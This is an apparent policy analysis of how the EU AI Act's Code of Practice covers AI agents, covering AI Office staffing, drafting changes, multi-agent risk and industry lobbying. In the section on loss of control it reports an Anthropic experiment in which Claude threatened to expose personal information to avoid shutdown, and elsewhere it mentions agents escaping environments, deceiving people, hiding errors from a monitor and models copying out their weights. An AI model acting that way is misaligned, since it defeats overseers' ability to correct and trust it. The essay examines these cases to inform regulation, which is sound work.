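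The Omnibus removes part of this problem by putting a laboratory's own agents under the AI Office, which also supervises its models. Supervision of the travel firm's agent remains split, with the AI Office responsible for the model and a national authority responsible for the system. There is a reasonable case for this split, because the AI Office could not supervise every small software company in the EU, and a national authority knows its local market and language. However, it works only if the AI Office and the national authorities exchange information quickly.

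Gardhouse and colleagues are also concerned about staffing. They put the AI Office at 125 employees in six units in late 2025, and describe slow hiring and pressure to balance nationalities. Its senior technical staff earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They also found no clear plan for how the AI Office would get the computing power needed for evaluations, whereas the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

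Staffing has grown a little since then. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit is larger than METR, which has 30 employees, but METR concentrates on what agents can do, while the unit has many other risks to cover. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the unit. A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

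Whether 40 people are enough depends on how many providers they supervise. If the safety chapter applies to 5 to 15 providers, as its drafters intended, the unit has roughly three to eight people for each. That could be enough to read Model Reports closely and question them, but it is far too few to build and run the AI Office's own tests of each new model with browsers, payment tools and several kinds of scaffolding, especially when providers release models every few months.

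The Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose work covers systemic risk, evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). It also named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, whose tasks include model testing. The panel can advise on how to test agents, but its members have other jobs and can't replace permanent staff.

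The measure aimed most directly at agents is a European Commission call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety, which includes one lot, or separate contract, for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. This answers part of Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism, because the AI Office can pay specialists it could not hire on its own salary scale. The Commission does not appear to have published any results from the contract. Even a good test method would not be used on the travel firm's agent unless the AI Office shared it with the national authority that supervises the firm.

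## Does the Code cover agents well enough?

The Code covers a single agent on a systemic-risk model fairly well, but it offers little on groups of agents that different companies run. It adds no safety duties for agents on smaller models, because the Act gives those models' providers none. Researchers who study agents mostly want the Code to go further, but several companies and industry groups complained during the drafting that it went further than the Act.

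### What the drafters changed

In the drafting plan for the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), the drafters wrote that it "may also be necessary" to add measures for certain models used in agentic systems. The final safety chapter, published in July 2025, has no such measures. The draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, by the Commission's count. The final chapter has ten, and all of them apply to a systemic-risk model whether or not anyone builds agents on it.

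| Subject | Third draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Models inside AI systems | A separate measure on "reasonably foreseeable" integrations | Tests must match planned integrations and known ones for similar models; "reasonably foreseeable" survives in a recital |
| Information from agent builders | Best efforts to obtain it where other monitoring falls short | A recital on the importance of cooperation |
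| Monitoring after release | Examples include new methods for monitoring agents | Examples do not mention agents |
| Sharing safety tools | A duty for larger signatories, partly because models interact | A recital on the advantages of sharing |
| Safe ecosystems of agents | Examples include a reputation system | Model identification replaces the reputation system |
| Risk scenarios | At least one per risk, covering foreseeable uses and misuses | An "appropriate" number |
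| Glossary entry for "model" | None | Covers versions with access to different tools |

The list of risk sources hardly changed. Autonomy, tool use, weak oversight and collusion between models were all in the draft already.

The most important loss for agents during drafting was the duty to ask firms that build on a model for information. The second draft required signatories to collect it through their licences, the third required only best efforts, and the final text covers it only in a recital. One version of the duty in the third draft would have achieved little, because it applied only to signatories that did not build their own model into any system, and most large laboratories sell a chatbot. But a second version, on monitoring after release, had no such limit. If a laboratory's own records did not show whether travel-booking agents ask for approval before paying, it would have had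 to try to find out from the firms that built them. Under the final text, it can rely on market research and state its assumptions.

The final text is clearer about tools than the draft. Besides the new glossary entry, it lists access to additional tools as a possible reason to update the Model Report, where the draft mentioned only changed affordances. This helps the AI Office when a provider adds a payment tool to an old model and argues that the model has not changed.

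### How far does "foreseeable" reach?

Gardhouse and Oueslati asked the AI Office three questions in May 2026. The first was what a risk assessment must contain when a provider considers the foreseeable integration of its model into agents.

For integrations, the Code's binding text on testing sets a minimum that depends on what the provider plans and knows, and only recital (b) uses the word "foreseeable". A provider therefore can't avoid the minimum by claiming that nobody could have predicted a kind of agent it already knew about.

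Beyond that minimum, the Code does not specify how hard a provider must look for unfamiliar agents or how many designs it must test. One laboratory might test four designs and another forty, and both could call their choice appropriate. The AI Office would see the difference in their Model Reports, but it has not published a standard for judging which did enough.

A short list of reference agents would settle much of this. The AI Office could ask every signatory to test, for example, a browsing agent that can make payments, a coding agent with shell access, and a group of agents that divide up a task. Results would then be comparable between laboratories, which they rarely are now. Providers might tune their models to the listed designs and neglect others, so the AI Office would have to update the list regularly and treat it only as a minimum.

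### What would keep an agent under control?

The second question is which safeguards against loss of control are adequate for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that shows why this is difficult to answer. Claude worked in a simulated company, where it had access to internal emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that managers planned to shut it down. Claude reasoned that it could not pursue its goal while offline, and threatened to reveal someone's personal information unless the plan was cancelled.

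The model provider can train a model not to do this and can monitor what the model writes. But the company that built the agent decides whether the agent can send emails without approval, and requiring approval may be the most reliable control.

The Code sets out a process for managing risk in some detail, but it sets no minimum safeguards. Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The signatory's safety framework must describe the safeguards it would need at each risk tier, and its Model Report must describe the safeguards it has chosen and their limitations. Measure 5.1 gives only examples of safeguards, such as filters and training the model to refuse certain requests.

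The chapter is more specific about the theft of a model's weights. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, Appendix 4 lists security objectives with a specific measure for each, including 256-bit encryption and a review of access rights at least every six months. A signatory may depart from a listed measure only if it meets the same objective another way. The appendix also counts AI models among possible insider threats and lists sandboxes as a way to stop a model from copying itself out. Providers therefore have concrete instructions for handling a model that tries to steal its own weights, but not for handling an agent that blackmails a manager or ignores an order to stop buying tickets.

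The difference exists because computer security is an old field with established standards, while the chapter's recital (f) calls the search for effective AI safety methods "an evolving challenge". A fixed list of safety methods can go out of date quickly. Many people in 2025 would have put monitoring of a model's written reasoning near the top, but a year later OpenAI's monitor missed most deliberate errors when GPT-6 Astra was instructed to hide them.

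But Appendix 4 mostly avoids that problem by separating objectives from techniques, and the same format would suit loss of control. The objectives might be that a person can stop the agent within a set time and that the agent cannot widen its own permissions or alter its logs. Signatories would choose the techniques. Some actions would also need a check beforehand, because stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Gardhouse and Oueslati make this point about the stop button that Article 14 requires for high-risk systems. A mild example is a non-refundable ticket that the agent has already bought.

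A model provider could not meet all of these objectives alone. It could build the stop function into its own agents and toolkits and offer it to builders who write their own scaffolding, but it could only require those builders to use it through its contract with them.

### Who handles risks between agents?

Gardhouse and Oueslati's third question concerns harm that arises from interactions between agents, when no single output is harmful. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, examines this problem for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. (Nugteren also works on responsible AI at Microsoft.)

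Nugteren gives the example of the 2010 Flash Crash. One large sell order set off a chain reaction among automated trading programs that briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion in market value, although no individual program malfunctioned. In a more recent experiment, two language models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked separately.

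The second example is weaker evidence about accidents than Nugteren suggests. Judging by its title, the underlying study, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, is about people who combine models on purpose. Both models are also old now. The study still shows that testing each model separately can miss what the two can do together.

The Code lists collusion and miscoordination only as potential sources of risk, and it gives techniques for safe ecosystems of agents as optional examples. Nugteren overstates this by saying the Code requires providers to evaluate both sources and use the techniques.

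Gardhouse and Oueslati err slightly in the other direction when they write that the Code leaves open whether model providers bear any responsibility for such risks. The Code's risk sources include factors that do harm only in combination with others, so a laboratory can't ignore a systemic risk just because another company's agent is also involved. They are right that the Code gives almost no guidance on how to reduce such a risk. It also doesn't divide the work between laboratories when the travel firm's agent runs on one laboratory's model and the hotel's sales agent runs on another's. Each laboratory might test its model only against copies of itself, leaving the interaction between the two models untested.

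Providers cannot test every combination of agents. The 30 widely used agents in the AI Agent Index alone make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Nugteren accepts this and proposes that providers test types of situation instead, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions, or coordination with systems that pursue different goals. Model providers would document how their models behave in these situations and state where they have not tested them with other agents.

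That last proposal could take effect almost at once. The Model Report must already explain the provider's assumptions about how others will use its model, so the provider could easily add one sentence there, such as "we tested this model only on its own." The AI Office would then know where to ask questions. Builders would benefit too if the same sentence appeared in the documentation they receive.

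Nugteren also wants agents to carry verifiable identifiers and keep logs that let investigators reconstruct an interaction, because the cause of a failure is hard to find. In a 2025 study that Nugteren cites, AI identified which agent caused a group of agents to fail in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Human experts spent over 30 hours labelling the records and remained unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. Today's models would probably do better, but the researchers had the full records. If an interaction between a travel-booking agent and a hotel's agent failed, each company would have only its own records.

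Nugteren proposes a procedure for joint investigations, which the AI Office would coordinate. Nugteren also criticises the draft guidance on incidents with high-risk systems because it gives outsiders no way to report a pattern that no single company can see. The Code partly meets this criticism for systemic-risk models, because signatories must help third parties report serious incidents. But those reports may go to one signatory at a time, so somebody would still have to combine them to see a pattern across companies.

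The AI Act need not cover every such risk. If hotel agents and travel agents settle on higher prices, Nugteren would leave the matter to competition law, which already deals with cartels.

### Rules for models, risks in use

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue, more generally, that rules built around a single model or system will probably miss risks that arise when people use agents in real settings. In their view, the Act rests on the assumptions that a regulator can define the boundaries of an AI product when it enters the market, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clearly separate role.

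The second assumption fits the Act's high-risk rules better than it fits the Code, because the Code requires signatories to keep assessing a model after release. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves note that the Code's risk sources closely match the problems of agents. The Code is weaker on how the provider learns about changes. The provider must act on what it finds, but no measure expressly requires it to ask the builders, who would hear of changes first, now that the drafters have removed the best-efforts duty.

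The third assumption is harder to defend. In the travel case, the laboratory chose the training, the firm chose the permissions, the hotel chose its own agent, and the customer wrote the request. Each could blame the others. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem".

Nugteren proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company can see. Model providers would report what they know about their models, while builders and deployers would be mainly responsible for testing agents in their own environments. The principle is sensible and largely matches the distinction between owning scaffolding and having to consider it. But it only works if builders have a duty to test, and most don't. The travel firm, for example, can see its payment tool better than anyone else, but the Act does not require the firm to test it.

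### Agents on smaller models

The gap is wider if the travel firm uses a model below the systemic-risk threshold. That model's provider has only the basic duties of Article 53, such as documentation, so nobody has to assess what the agent might do. Nugteren points out that many such agents could together cause harm that no single provider has to consider.

The Code could not have fixed this, because a code of practice can't impose duties that the Act does not contain. Most of the proposals therefore concern the Act's rules on systems. According to Nugteren's summary, Oueslati and Staes-Polet argue in *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report for The Future Society, that autonomous action, tool use and coordination between agents may justify additions to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Yousefi and colleagues go further and propose a "Risk Jump", under which a sufficiently autonomous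 system would count as high-risk whatever its field.

Nugteren thinks the idea deserves serious consideration but would not base the classification on autonomy alone. It would also depend on whether an agent can start tasks long after the original instruction, and on how sensitive its tools are. Access to a bank account, for example, is much more sensitive than access to a search engine.

By that standard, the travel agent might become high-risk because it holds the customer's card. The Act would then cover mistakes such as the ticket for the wrong month, and the firm would have to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight. It would also have to complete a conformity assessment, which seems excessive for a three-person firm and a mistake that costs €180. A narrower rule, such as requiring confirmation of payments above a certain amount, would prevent most of the same harm.

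Article 7, as adopted in 2024, is also a legal obstacle, because it lets the Commission add new uses to Annex III only within the eight areas already listed there. None of those areas covers holiday bookings or autonomy as such. The Commission could use this power for agents in employment or education, but a rule for autonomous agents in every field would need new legislation.

The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems help with a smaller part of the problem. According to Nugteren, they treat linked components, expressly including agents, as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A firm could not escape the rules by splitting a recruitment agent into five harmless-looking ones. But the guidelines do not cover agents that belong to different companies and happen to interact.

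### The complaint that the Code asks too much

Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve industry associations, by contrast, considered the third draft an improvement but still too cumbersome, especially on reporting.

An unsigned paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, makes the argument in more detail. Germany's economy ministry received it on 8 April 2025, according to the country's public register of lobbying (Lobbyregister, 2025). Microsoft's German subsidiary probably sent it, because the time stamps match those in the subsidiary's register entry (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025).

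On agents, the paper mainly argues that the draft confused models with systems. It argues that because the Act already regulates systems, the Code should not oblige model providers to evaluate how other companies deploy them. Its proposals would have made it optional to consider the surrounding system. The paper also recommended making outside testing voluntary, dropping harmful manipulation from the main list of risks, and ending the reporting of near misses.

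Industry got part of what it wanted. The final text dropped the separate measure on models inside systems, made collecting information about breaches of usage rules an example rather than a duty, and made the required qualifications for testers indicative. But it still requires outside testing, with exceptions, lists manipulation as one of the four specified risks, and requires tests to use scaffolding equivalent to what customers use. BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed the final text's "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act". Lobbying may not have caused the changes, since the drafters also wanted a shorter text.

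The complaint about external testing has some merit. The paper cites recital 114 of the Act, which allows internal or external testing, and the Code is stricter. Providers that refuse to sign the Code face more questions from the AI Office, so it is not entirely voluntary in practice. There is still a good case for the stricter rule, because a provider that is the only tester of its own model has an interest in the result.

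The argument about systems is much weaker. It depends on someone else dealing with the risks of deployment, but most agents are outside the high-risk rules. Even where those rules apply, they address the particular use. A recruitment firm has to check whether its agent discriminates, not whether the underlying model could carry out cyberattacks across the EU. Article 55 also expressly covers risks from a model's use. Under the Code, the laboratory tests its own model in a realistic setup, which is very different from certifying its customers' products.

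Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, defended duties on models by comparing models to car engines. Marcus said regulators set safety standards for engines rather than certifying each vehicle model built with one. But the EU also approves whole types of vehicle. That makes the comparison more useful for agents, because a safe engine does not make up for bad brakes, and the company that fits the brakes often did not build the engine.

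### Can interpretation fill the gaps?

The Code's defenders can point to recital (i), under which signatories must read every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. According to the recital, this is particularly important because AI develops so quickly. Under this rule, a laboratory could not ignore payment tools just because the chapter never mentions them.

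Purpose helps to interpret the Code when a word such as "affordance" or "appropriate" has several possible meanings. It is much less helpful for restoring a duty that the drafters removed, such as best efforts to get information from builders, because a court could treat the deletion as deliberate. The AI Office would then have to argue from Article 55 itself, which it could do because the Code doesn't cover everything the Act requires. The third draft stated that the lack of a specific measure does not release a provider from its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

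The European Commission says the Act's existing definitions cover agents. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, similarly called the Act a strong basis for dealing with AI bots, and mentioned that agents had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that the Act applies but want to know what it requires, which the Commission's position doesn't answer.

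The last sentence of recital (i) is more promising because it requires signatories to read the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The AI Office could define what counts as a reasonable search for new kinds of agents, or set minimum objectives for keeping them under control, without amending the Code. This guidance could not contradict the Act, but it would be hard for signatories to ignore.

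### Reviews and guidance so far

The experts who led the drafting wanted this kind of continuing guidance. In their July 2025 statement, they also asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for emergency updates in rare cases. The third draft contained similar recommendations in an appendix, but the final safety chapter has no timetable for its own review.

No review of the Code appears to have begun by early December 2026, and the AI Office does not seem to have issued guidance on how it applies to agents. A two-year cycle would put the first review in July 2027. That is a long wait given how much agents have changed since the drafters finished the Code.

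In October 2026, the Commission's digital department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It includes a detailed checklist. Its interpretation relies partly on the purpose of the text, which shows how the same method could work for agents. A similar report on Appendix 3.2 would answer much of Gardhouse and Oueslati's first question.

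The Commission's other recent texts on agents concern AI systems rather than models. Nugteren reports that its draft guidelines on Article 50, also from May 2026, confirm that the transparency rules cover agents and that an interaction can consist of actions as well as words. If the travel agent contacts a hotel and a person is likely to answer, it must disclose that it is an AI. Nugteren objects that this still leaves customers unaware when several agents have shaped a single result.

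The AI Office is at least following the technology. Uuk reports that its November briefing to the Act's Advisory Forum also covered recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. This monitoring, the agent evaluations it plans to buy in and the answers to its first information requests should together give it enough material to write guidance on agents well before a formal review.
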